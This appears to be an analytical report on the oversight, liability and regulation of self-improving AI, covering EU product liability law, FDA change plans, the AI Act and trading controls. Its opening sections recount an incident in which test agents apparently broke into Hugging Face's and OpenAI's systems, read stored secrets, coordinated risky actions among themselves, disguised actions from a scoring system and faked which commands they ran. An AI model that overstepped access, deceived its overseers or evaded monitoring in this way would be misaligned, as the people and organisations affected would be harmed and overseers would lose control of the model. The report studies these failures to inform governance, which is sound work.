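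The main attack ran from 11 to 13 July, when Hugging Face locked the agents out. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face a day later. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI found out it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. The agents had meanwhile broken into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026).

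OpenAI's staff could see some of what the agents were doing and had the authority to stop them, but did not understand how serious the activity was until the damage was done. Even an attentive supervisor would sometimes have had little time to intervene. The agents had developed their own veto system, and one announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

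The incident was a failure to supervise agents rather than a case of self-improvement, but part of OpenAI's account is relevant to self-improving AI. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the attack during the weeks when agents had unintended access to a message board and the internet. Its investigation also found that some training had rewarded models for getting around restrictions. If people can fail to notice a model learning a bad habit in training they run themselves, they could miss it more easily in training that an AI runs.

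Reviewing the incident was also difficult. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for a person to read in that time. They gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. They may also have misled the investigators on purpose, though the investigators found no sign of this. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. All the examples the investigators found were small tests. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they could not have done a similar investigation in that time without AI.

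OpenAI set the scope of the outside report and could remove non-public information from it. The company left out how well its safeguards had worked and how it had investigated the attack, so readers cannot tell from the report who at OpenAI should have acted sooner.

Some evidence is encouraging. The agents tried to disguise their actions from the scoring system but made little effort to hide their reasoning, so a monitor that read it could probably have raised the alarm. OpenAI says that safeguards in its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe. It has promised to monitor agents' reasoning more closely, and CyberScoop reports that staff will receive alerts about problems within 30 minutes. That would have been fast enough in July, because the attack took days to develop. But OpenAI's staff received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue.

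### The AI Security Institute's letter

On 30 November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published a letter to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that, if development continues on its present course, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It added that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times reported these passages in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

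The institute has tested many frontier models and does not sell any, so its concern deserves attention. But it wrote only that AI *could* outpace oversight, and a lack of evidence that safety techniques will work does not show that they will fail. The letter also compares the pace of AI progress, which researchers measure, with the pace of improvements in oversight, which they mostly don't. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the institute had found that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February every five months or less. No comparable figure exists for oversight. Companies could begin to provide one by publishing how much AI-written code people review and how many planted errors they find.

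Burnham quoted the institute's caveat to a parliamentary committee, but his own warning was less cautious. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he says the world is approaching "a dangerous tipping point" as AI moves towards building itself without human control. He was seeking support for an international compact on AI, which gave him a reason to stress the urgency.

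### Whether ordinary management is enough

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes broad agreement that systems capable of recursive self-improvement need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what form it should take. Critics can reply that companies should first try existing oversight methods.

Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, takes the recent incidents seriously but argues that the word "rogue" treats software as human and obscures the important issues. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security advisory firm IANS, points to gaps in monitoring and governance and to missed warning signs. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asks why the US authorities have not charged OpenAI under an existing computer crime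 law. He compares the attack to the Morris worm, a program that escaped from an experiment in 1988 and spread across the early internet.

Their comments suggest that companies take people out of the loop because people are slow and expensive, and that the companies remain responsible for that choice. Similarly, if a factory runs its machines faster than its inspectors can check the products, the managers are at fault rather than the machines, because the managers can slow the machines down or hire more inspectors.

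This reading fits the Hugging Face incident well. OpenAI chose to run tens of thousands of agents at once, gave many of them impossible tasks, left out monitoring it used elsewhere, and continued after an alert. A competent manager could have made each of these decisions differently without a new theory of oversight.

A requirement for human oversight is harder to apply when the person in charge cannot follow the work. Suppose that a laboratory requires its research director to approve every training run. Since the last run, AI has made 4,000 changes to the code, tested them, and summarised the results in three pages. The director may inspect any change and refuse approval, but she has one day to decide. She reads the summary, asks two questions, gets sensible answers and signs.

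Managers often approve work that they could not do themselves. A hospital director may know nothing about surgery, but she can check a surgeon's record and ask another surgeon for an opinion, and both surgeons could lose their licences. A research director overseeing an AI that changes itself has less to rely on. The AI has no licence, its record comes partly from earlier versions, and a second opinion may come from a similar model that makes the same mistakes.

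A defender of ordinary management can say that the laboratory should slow down until someone can follow the work. It could allow fewer changes per run, give the director a month to review them, or pay independent engineers to check the most important parts. This is a good answer and keeps responsibility with the company, but it does not settle how much the director has to understand. Competition pushes laboratories towards a low standard, and if they all approve training runs based on a three-page summary, that will come to seem normal.

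The National Law Review article proposes that the person responsible for a highly autonomous system should understand it well enough to know when to pause it. A company could test this by planting known faults in the changes the system makes to itself, as airports test their screeners with images of weapons. If the responsible person and her staff approve eight out of ten faulty changes, her approval offers little protection, even though she has full authority to refuse. The company would have to repeat the test as the system changed, because staff who had learned to find one version's mistakes might miss those of the next.

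## Who is liable when a system has changed itself

If nobody at a company understood a change its AI made to itself, it may be hard to show that anyone there did wrong by allowing it. The argument's fourth premise is that self-improvement weakens liability for this reason. The victim may then get no compensation, and the company has less reason to be careful. How often this happens depends on the kind of liability the court applies.

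### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named this problem in 2004 in *The responsibility gap*, which argued that learning machines leave nobody whom we can fairly hold responsible for what they do. He starts from a condition most people accept, that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and was free to act differently. This condition works well for ordinary machines. The owner can learn from the manual what the machine will do, and by using it that way she takes over control and responsibility from the maker. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible because candles are not supposed to explode.

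A machine that learns during use changes from what its manual describes. Matthias imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and adjusts itself to shorten waiting times. One day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The maker could not have predicted this or prevented all such errors, because the lift learns by trial and error.

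Matthias thinks programmers have lost control gradually. A programmer who writes every line can find and correct each mistake, but one who trains a neural network can only test it from outside, and one who lets programs evolve by random variation and selection has built "a machine that programs itself". He concludes that neither the maker nor the owner has enough control to be responsible, and that society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

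One reply is that the maker chose to sell a lift that experiments on its passengers. It knew that such lifts sometimes strand people, even though it didn't know that this executive would miss this meeting. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a maker might answer for selling the lift without proper warnings, though he adds that there may have been no safer kind to sell. He also grants that the maker may know how often its lifts fail, but he dismisses this knowledge because it doesn't guarantee what will happen on a particular ride.

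People hold a bus company responsible for neglecting its brakes even though it doesn't know which bus will crash. That reasoning is harder to apply to a system that can rewrite itself, because a failure rate measured on one version may not hold for the next. Even then, someone decided how much the system could change and could be held responsible for that decision.

Another reply is that the law can make someone pay without blaming them. Matthias mostly discusses moral and legal responsibility together, but legal systems often separate them. For example, an employer usually has to pay when an employee drives carelessly on the job, even if it chose and trained the driver well. Payment doesn't remove the moral problem, since a bereaved family may also want a person to admit a mistake. But it compensates victims and gives makers a reason to take care, which is most of what the fourth premise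 requires of liability.

### Scherer's certificates

A court can excuse a careless defendant if a later event, called a superseding cause, intervened between the carelessness and the harm. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), the American lawyer Matthew Scherer warned that courts might treat what a learning system experiences after its sale as such an event.

He also explained why surprising behaviour is a poor excuse. C-Path, a program that analyses breast cancer samples, found that the tissue around a tumour predicted a patient's prospects better than the cancer cells themselves, contrary to medical opinion at the time. Designers want AI to find solutions that people would miss, and customers pay for that. A maker may therefore have intended its system to act in unforeseen ways, even if it did not foresee a particular act.

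Scherer proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe but have no power to ban uncertified ones. A company could submit its code and test results, and the agency would run its own tests. If a certified system then hurt someone, the victim would have to prove negligence, and a public fund would pay whatever insolvent companies could not. If the system was uncertified, liability would be strict, and the victim could recover the full amount from any company that had developed, sold or operated it. This difference in liability would give companies a strong financial reason to seek voluntary certification.

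But a certificate covers a particular version. Scherer expected disputes about whether a system still matched the certified one, and wanted courts to identify the point at which it stopped matching. Defendants responsible for the system before that point would keep the lighter liability, and those responsible after it would face strict liability. This works well if a retailer tampered with the product, but if the system altered itself, the same company may be responsible both before and after the change.

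Scherer also suggested a shorter procedure for new versions, which would suit a system that changes once a year but not one that changes every night. The maker of a system that changes nightly would have to restrict its changes or accept strict liability for whatever it turned into. That seems fair when a company lets its product change unsupervised, provided that the company can pay the damages. Scherer accepted that a true catastrophic risk might justify requiring approval before sale, as for medicines.

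### A heater that revised itself three times

Suppose a company sells an electric heater in January 2027. An AI agent inside it rewrites the control program to save energy. The company can send updates over the internet, but it doesn't review the agent's changes. The heater's owner is a translator who rents her flat, and the agent first adjusts the heating to the hours when she is at home. Later it writes a faster tool for reading the temperature sensor. If the sensor stops responding, this tool repeats the last reading. In March 2030 the agent removes a rule that switched the heater off after two hours of continuous use, because the rule had never seemed necessary.

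The new sensor tool was safe while the two-hour limit existed, and removing the limit would have been safe with the old tool. One night the sensor gets stuck reading 16 degrees, so the heater keeps running in a room that is already hot and starts a fire that injures the translator.

To win a negligence claim, the person suing has to show that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused a kind of harm it should have foreseen. The company can answer that no employee wrote or saw the system's changes to itself, and that nobody would have predicted how they would combine. California's AB 316 rules out blaming the AI's autonomy, but it would still let the company argue that the combined effect was unforeseeable.

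She can reasonably respond that nobody needed to predict these two changes to know that heaters can start fires. The company could have put the two-hour limit where the agent could not edit it, or tested each revision with the sensor unplugged. A court would probably find the company careless.

Her claim would be much weaker if the heater had passed every test that a competent engineer would think of, because the company would then have been careful and so would not be liable for negligence. She might also struggle to find out what had happened, because the evidence is in the company's records, if it kept any.

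Many legal systems impose strict liability for especially dangerous activities, such as blasting rock or keeping tigers. American courts usually ask whether an activity stays highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care, and whether it is uncommon. A home heater would not qualify. Full recursive self-improvement is a better candidate, but a victim would have to convince the court of a danger that experts still dispute. If she succeeded, strict liability would give laboratories a reason to run fewer rounds of improvement, which negligence law seldom does.

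### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

Under product liability, the translator must prove that the heater was defective and that the defect caused her loss, but not that the company was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law that legislators wrote with physical goods in mind.

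The revised EU Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December. Older products stay under the old law, so the two regimes will run side by side, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). Member states had until 9 December to write the directive into national law. By June only Hungary had done so, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*.

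The directive treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. Software licences commonly exclude liability, but a company cannot use such a term to avoid liability under the directive. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release.

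The recitals of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which explain its purpose and help courts interpret it, come close to offering a direct answer to Matthias. Under recital 32 of the version prepared for signature, a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

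A maker can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. The heater company cannot use this defence, because Article 11 of the European Union directive withdraws it when the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the maker's control. The maker keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. The company is therefore as liable for what the agent did in 2030 as for the program it installed in 2027.

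A maker that sold its heater with no means of updating it would have a better case. It could argue that its control ended at the sale and that the agent created the defect later. The translator could answer that the heater was defective from the start, because its agent was able to delete a safety limit. Recital 32 supports her, but courts have not settled the point. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then supplies it or puts it into service is also liable as its manufacturer. This rule applies only to a "natural or legal person", so it cannot make the agent liable.

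Self-modification can also extend the period in which victims may sue. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after a product reaches the market, which for this heater means January 2037. A substantial modification restarts the ten years, and according to the European Union recitals, an AI system's continuous learning can produce one. Where safety rules set no other threshold, a change is substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and also alters the danger. If removing the two-hour limit was substantial, the period runs until March 2040. According to Jones Day, a later modification may also bring a product from before December 2026 under the new rules.

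The translator still has to prove that there was a defect and that it caused the fire. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose its evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If proof remains excessively difficult because the technology is complex, she only has to show that a defect is likely or that it likely caused the fire, without explaining how the AI works. The company may then try to rebut the presumption.

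The company has one more defence, which Guillem Izquierdo Grau's *Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* counts among the pillars of product liability. A maker is not liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. The test is what anyone could have known, including while the maker kept control of the product. The heater company could not use this defence just because it did not know what the agent had written, since unplugging the sensor would have exposed the fault. The defence might succeed for a developer whose model had lost a safety property that no existing test could measure. Member states may keep existing laws that exclude this defence, or exclude it for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies it.

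The directive also leaves out many losses. The table assumes that the translator can prove carelessness under negligence and a defect under the directive.

| Loss | Negligence | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Her burns, and earnings lost while she recovers | Yes | Yes |
| Her furniture | Yes | Yes |
| Family photographs with no other copy | Depends on the country | Yes |
| A computer she uses only for work | Yes | No |
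| Damage to the building, which a company owns | Yes, to the company | No |
| Electricity the heater wasted before the fire | Depends on the country; easier under a contract | No |

A bank that sells an agent under its own brand would be liable without fault if the agent injured someone, but not if it emptied their account. This omission is important because many agents handle purchases and investments. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses that its AI agent causes.

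In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault-based claims, including some for financial loss. Paul Micallef Grimaud's *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026) recounts that the Commission formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025, during a wider retreat from regulation. By October 2026 members of the European Parliament were arguing about whether to revive such rules. Ana-Maria Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026) quotes one Green member as saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". But the Product Liability Directive already covers software that causes a house fire, so new rules would matter most for losses that directive does not cover.

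*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Ramsha Jahangir, 2026) notes that incidents before release are also part of that debate. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test when they attacked Hugging Face in July. Even if the directive had applied by then, Hugging Face could not have used it, because only natural persons can claim. In addition, a laboratory that uses a model only internally and outside Europe has not put it on the European market or into service there. The directive therefore fills most of the responsibility gap for people injured by a product, but very little of it for the victims of a laboratory's internal work.

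### Legal status for machines

In a 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament pointed out the shortcomings of ordinary liability rules for robots that learn from their own experience and behave unforeseeably, as Micallef Grimaud describes. Among other ideas, it asked the Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" in the long run, a special legal status under which they would be responsible for repairing the damage they caused. Companies were a precedent, since they are not human but can own property and defend lawsuits.

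More than 150 experts opposed the idea in an open letter the following year. The Commission never proposed it, and in 2020 Parliament itself considered legal personality for AI unnecessary.

The practical objection to holding a robot liable is that it has only the money someone gives it. If its maker gives it €10,000 and it causes €1 million of harm, the victim gets €10,000 and the maker keeps the rest of its wealth. The maker also has less reason to build a safe robot, and the threat of bankruptcy does not deter the robot. In *We, the Robots?*, Simon Chesterman takes headings in his chapter on personality from an old complaint that companies have no soul to be damned and no body to kick.

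Scherer describes a more careful version in which an AI could own assets, and its owners would lose their protection from liability if it had too few. A victim could then claim against the AI without working out which of several companies was at fault. But compulsory insurance would do the same without making the AI a legal person. Self-improvement adds a difficulty, because an AI that built a successor might leave its debts with the old legal person while the new one carried on the business.

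Companies may be able to get a similar result under existing law. *Self-Driving Corporations?* (Armour and Eidenmüller, 2020) considers subsidiaries that AI runs without human directors. Nobody in such a subsidiary would have a director's duty to supervise it, and a parent company could find it an attractive way to avoid liability. The paper's suggested remedies include advance official assessment of the controlling software, and strict liability with compulsory insurance.

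They also consider making shareholders pay for harm in proportion to their shares. If a subsidiary with €1 million caused €50 million of harm, a shareholder with a 10% stake would owe €4.9 million of the €49 million shortfall, and a parent that owned the whole subsidiary would owe all of it. This prevents a rich parent from using a poor subsidiary to avoid liability, but it does not help if the parent cannot pay either.

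### Harm beyond the reach of lawsuits

No rule about fault or defects can make a company pay more than it has, which is why the owners in the trillion-dollar example spent too little on safety. Insurance raises the amount available, but insurers limit their policies and need to estimate how often claims will arise, which is hard for a product whose next version may behave differently. The European Union directive allows but does not require member states to compensate victims when the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist. It excludes nuclear accidents covered by international conventions, which make the operator of a nuclear plant strictly liable and require it to hold insurance or other financial security. The law therefore already has separate rules for one industry that could cause more damage than its companies can pay for.

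Sometimes there is nobody to sue. The developer may have given the software away as a hobby, or an agent may have copied itself so often that nobody can tell where it came from. The company may have closed years before the harm appeared. A fund could still compensate the victims, and if many companies paid into it according to the risks they took, they would keep some of their incentive to be careful.

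Scherer distinguishes between losing local control of a system, when the people legally responsible for it can no longer control it, and losing general control, when nobody can. After a local loss, a court can still order those people to pay, and someone else may be able to shut the system down. After a general loss, an order to stop the system would achieve nothing, and if the harm were large enough, there might be no working court to issue one.

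## Existing rules for products that change after approval

Lawsuits begin only after someone has suffered harm, but regulators also set conditions in advance for medical devices, machines, aircraft and trading software. Most of these regulators decide beforehand how far a product may change without a new approval.

### Medical devices

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This rule works well for a hip implant but badly for a program that reads scans, because the program may get better each time its maker retrains it, and patients would have to wait for the FDA to review each improvement.

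In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve planned changes in advance. The agency's name for a pre-approved change plan is a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what one should contain, and the FDA's 2025 edition keeps the same three parts:

- A description of each planned change. It also states how often the device will change, whether software will make the changes automatically, and whether every copy will change in the same way or adapt to local patients.
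- The method for making and testing the changes. The maker specifies the data, the retraining procedure, the tests and the scores a new version must reach, and how it will tell users about the update.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the tests will keep the risks under control.

A maker that follows its approved plan can release the changed device without asking the FDA again. If it makes a significant change outside the plan, it will probably need a new application. Selling the changed device without one is generally illegal, and the FDA can go to court or have the device seized.

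One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a program that examines chest X-rays of hospital patients with feeding tubes. When a tube seems to be in the wrong place, the program flags the image so a radiologist can look at it sooner. The maker plans to retrain the program on new images so that it finds more misplaced tubes, and to make it work with more X-ray machines.

The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose that the approved version finds 88% of misplaced tubes. Under the plan, the maker must test each new version on 500 previously unused images of misplaced tubes, and may release it only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is above 88%. After retraining, the program finds 470 of the 500, or 94%, with an interval of about 92% to 96%, so the maker can release the new version.

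If the maker had used only 50 images and the program had found 47, the rate would also be 94%, but the interval would run from about 84% to 98%, so the new version might be worse than the old one. The plan fixes the size of the test in advance so that the maker can't stop as soon as the results look good.

The maker then uses the same images to teach the program to recognise a collapsed lung. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but the maker still has to apply again because the plan did not include it. A maker also has to apply again if it makes a planned change but departs from the agreed method. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains a program for ventilator settings as planned, but needs a new application because it has to judge the results against a different standard from the one it had specified.

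A third example, closer to the worry about self-improvement, is a program that sounds an alarm in an intensive care unit when a patient's condition becomes unstable. After routine retraining, the maker notices that the program can now predict instability before it starts, which nobody had planned. The maker wants to advertise this ability, so it has to apply again. If the maker had not noticed, the program would have gone into use with an ability that neither the maker nor the regulator knew about. The consequences would probably be small, because the program can only sound an alarm.

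The FDA will consider plans for software that changes itself automatically, though it regards them as more complex and advises makers to set clear boundaries. The law therefore already leaves room for a product that improves without a person approving each change, even in a field where mistakes can kill. But the FDA recommends limiting any plan to a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, and the device must keep its intended use.

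The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises that these plans can materially shorten the time it takes to bring improvements to market. Yet RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* describes a study of the years 2023 to 2025 which found that most makers of AI devices do not use one. Makers may rarely retrain their devices, or they may find it hard to say in advance what they will want to change. This low use leaves regulators with less experience of the plans than one might expect.

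### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Adaptiveness means the system can learn and change while in use. Because of the word "may", a system that never changes can also count as AI, so the definition does not single out systems that change themselves.

Change matters more in the rules for high-risk systems, such as programs that screen job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider does this itself for most uses on the Act's high-risk list. A "substantial modification" makes the product a new system that needs a new assessment. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects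 compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's purpose.

Article 43, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, makes an exception for systems that keep learning. A change in such a system or its performance does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and recorded it in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the provider must also have assessed the change in advance.

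CERRE, a think tank in Brussels, illustrates the test with a shop that uses AI to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The shop then starts using the system to choose employees for promotion, gives it attendance records, and adds a function that analyses applicants' videos. If the first assessment did not cover these changes, they are probably a substantial modification. Retraining on the past year's applications is harder to classify, because it resembles maintenance but may make the system slightly less accurate for some groups of people. CERRE wants official guidance with examples of changes that are substantial modifications and changes that are not. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would all benefit from predictable rules, supported or gave input to the series in which CERRE's report appeared.

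The exception resembles the FDA's plans, but an FDA official reviews the plan before the device goes on sale. Under the AI Act, most providers write the limits themselves and decide whether they are acceptable. CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A provider that describes future changes broadly will rarely have to repeat the assessment, although the changes must stay within the risks it assessed.

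Even well-chosen limits on one product can miss harm caused by interactions between products. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses a program to estimate each patient's risk before surgery. The maker retrains it on a larger group of patients, as its plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. But a second company's program uses these scores to set the sensitivity of the ward's alarms, and that company tested its program with the old scores. A patient whose score falls may now get a less sensitive alarm, even though nobody has changed the alarm program.

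The Act also has a rule on feedback loops. The shop's system might learn from the careers of the people the shop hired. Since the shop mostly hires applicants the system ranked highly, the system gets little data on applicants it wrongly ranked low, and an early bias can reinforce itself. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. This is the closest the high-risk rules come to recursion, but the rule covers biased outputs that return as inputs, not a system that gets better at improving itself.

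Companies do not have to follow any of these high-risk rules yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for listed uses, such as recruitment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

### Machines and aircraft

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, will replace an older directive on 20 January 2027 and is stricter about some parts that change themselves. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an independent body must assess six categories of product, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. For example, if a warehouse robot has a camera system that learns to recognise people and stops the robot before it hits them, the system's maker cannot certify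 it alone. Software that only plans the robot's route between the shelves is not in this category, because it does not perform a safety function.

Under the regulation, uncertainty about how to assess a new technology's risks is enough reason to put a category of dangerous machinery on this list. EU law therefore already accepts a lack of knowledge as grounds for outside review, provided that the product is also seriously dangerous.

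The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025) argues that the term covers models that stop learning before sale, because their hard-to-predict behaviour developed during training. Intertek is a testing company and would get more work under this reading. Its technical point is sound, but "evolving" better describes change during use. The machine-safety company IBF Solutions quotes a passage that requires makers to consider hazards they can foresee as "an intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour, which also seems to describe change after sale.

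Makers must limit how a machine's safety functions can change, including while the machine is learning. The machine must not change its own settings in ways that could create danger, and it must stay within its defined task and area of movement. A similar rule for the translator's heater would have prevented its agent from deleting the two-hour limit.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that finish learning before approval. An aircraft maker can collect flight data, retrain a model on the ground and seek approval for the new version, but the guidance provides no way to approve a model that learns during flight.

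Under EU aviation law, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves a design, every aircraft of that type has to match it, and changes to the design need approval. Companies whose design departments EASA has approved may approve minor changes themselves. This system slows improvement, but accident investigators know which version was flying, and pilots can expect the aircraft to behave as it did in training.

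### Trading software

Financial regulators mostly let firms design their own trading software and limit what it can do to the market. The case of Knight Capital shows why those limits have to work automatically. On 1 August 2012, the American broker lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had installed new code on seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a signal meant for the new code switched it on. While processing 212 customer orders, Knight's system made about four million unintended trades. Staff could not find the cause, and they made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly.

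People made all the mistakes, and the software had not changed itself. But Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, so it could not afford to wait until someone understood the fault.

The SEC already had a rule for such cases. Since 2011, brokers with direct access to an exchange have needed systems that automatically check orders before sending them and block any that exceed preset financial limits or look like errors. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to a system that could stop the orders. Knight paid a $12 million penalty.

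In the EU, firms that trade by algorithm must have someone chosen by senior management authorise each new or substantially updated algorithm. Their monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem, and the firms must be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately. This stop control works well for orders that nobody has accepted yet, but it would be less useful against an agent that had already copied private data.

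American brokers must also name the people who supervise their automated systems. Since 2017, the people mainly responsible for designing or significantly modifying share-trading algorithms have had to register with FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body. The rule assumes that a person makes the modification. If an algorithm redesigned itself, the firm would have to decide whom to register, and the obvious candidate would be whoever allowed the redesign.

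The National Law Review article that recommends named supervisors for AI proposes matching their duties to the system's autonomy. A model that drafts emails would need little supervision, while one that may modify its own code would need close, documented supervision. Regulators would also list forbidden conduct, such as escaping from a test environment, and each company would have to show how it prevents that conduct. The list would not need updating every time the technology changed.

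### Approving the limits of change

The common method is to approve limits on how a product may change instead of approving each change. The rules differ on who decides whether a particular change or action is within those limits.

| Rule | What is settled in advance | Who applies the limits afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change plan | Specific changes, tests and passing scores | The maker, which must keep records |
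| EU AI Act exception | Changes the provider foresaw and assessed | Usually the provider |
| EU Machinery Regulation | How far safety functions may change | The maker, after an independent assessment |
| European aviation guidance | The finished model, with no learning in flight | EASA, or an approved design department for minor changes |
| US trading controls | Financial limits and checks for mistaken orders | Software that checks each order |

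In most of these cases the maker supervises itself day to day, so the method depends on honest records and occasional inspections. Trading controls rely less on trust, because a separate system can block an order whatever the trading program does. These controls can still fail if a company sets a limit without connecting it to the system that enforces it, as Knight did.

The method would suit the programming agent that rewrites its own search tool. Its maker could let it change how it searches, but use access controls that the agent cannot edit to keep it out of customer databases. The maker could run the same safety tests on each new tool and restore the old one if a test failed, so nobody would have to approve each tool. The tests would need to measure safety as well as performance. For example, a plan that required an agent to refuse at least 98% of harmful requests would have kept the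 less safe version in Shao and colleagues' memory experiment out of use.

### A model that helps design its successor

A plan would be much harder to write for a frontier model that helps a laboratory design the next model. Even describing the planned changes would be a problem, because a laboratory cannot list 4,000 changes to its code before the AI has proposed them. A general promise to make the model better at research would give a regulator nothing specific to test.

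The plan would also have to state the model's purpose, but people use the same general-purpose model to write letters, check contracts and find security holes. CERRE observes that such systems generally have no assessed purpose to compare a later change against. A company that builds a recruitment tool on the model can supply a purpose, and the AI Act then makes it responsible for a high-risk system. This covers one use at a time, and only when somebody has chosen that use. CERRE warns that an agent might take up high-risk work on its own initiative, which the Act's rule on changes of purpose is poorly suited to handle.

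The FDA faces a milder form of this problem with medical devices that use generative AI, and published a discussion paper about it in August (FDA, 2026). These devices accept open-ended questions, so makers cannot test every input, and it may be unclear where a device's intended use ends, as Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains. The FDA is considering an assessment modelled on the training of doctors. A device would first be tested on its medical knowledge and safety, and its maker would then provide evidence from real or realistic clinical work.

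The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that makers might have to monitor both the device and its underlying general-purpose model. The FDA has not adopted any of this as policy. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says the agency expects to keep its existing approach, which is based on a product's intended use and risks.

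An examination would be less useful to an AI laboratory than to a hospital. Medical examiners know roughly what a good doctor must be able to do, and a doctor who passes does not produce a more capable doctor the following month. An AI laboratory's model, by contrast, is supposed to help build models with abilities that no earlier model had.

The passing scores in a change plan are also mostly minimums. For example, the next version of the X-ray program must find at least as many misplaced tubes as the last. With a frontier model, people worry more about abilities that turn out too strong, so its plan would need maximums, such as a level of hacking skill at which work must stop. These limits would cover only the abilities somebody had thought to measure, and the model would have to be prevented from changing them.

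A regulator could follow EASA and treat each successor as a new design, which the laboratory would have to freeze and test. This would work well as a check before public release. But inside the laboratory, the model might start helping to develop its own successor before the tests were finished, unless a rule also forbade that.

Most of these rules would not require a laboratory to get approval for using AI to design new models. A company submits an FDA change plan when it wants to market a device. The AI Act's high-risk rules do not cover this work either, because designing a new model is not a listed use and the Act exempts most research, though not tests under real-world conditions. The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models. The Machinery Regulation excludes machines built for research and temporary use in laboratories. A company could therefore use one model to build a second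 and the second to build a third, and these regulators might not examine any of them until the third.

Finance is the exception, because trading rules apply even to software that a firm writes only for its own use. The rules apply because the firm's orders reach a public exchange, where a mistake can hurt other people. Legislators could regulate AI laboratories similarly, with duties that begin when a company uses a model for a particular kind of work, even if it never sells the model.

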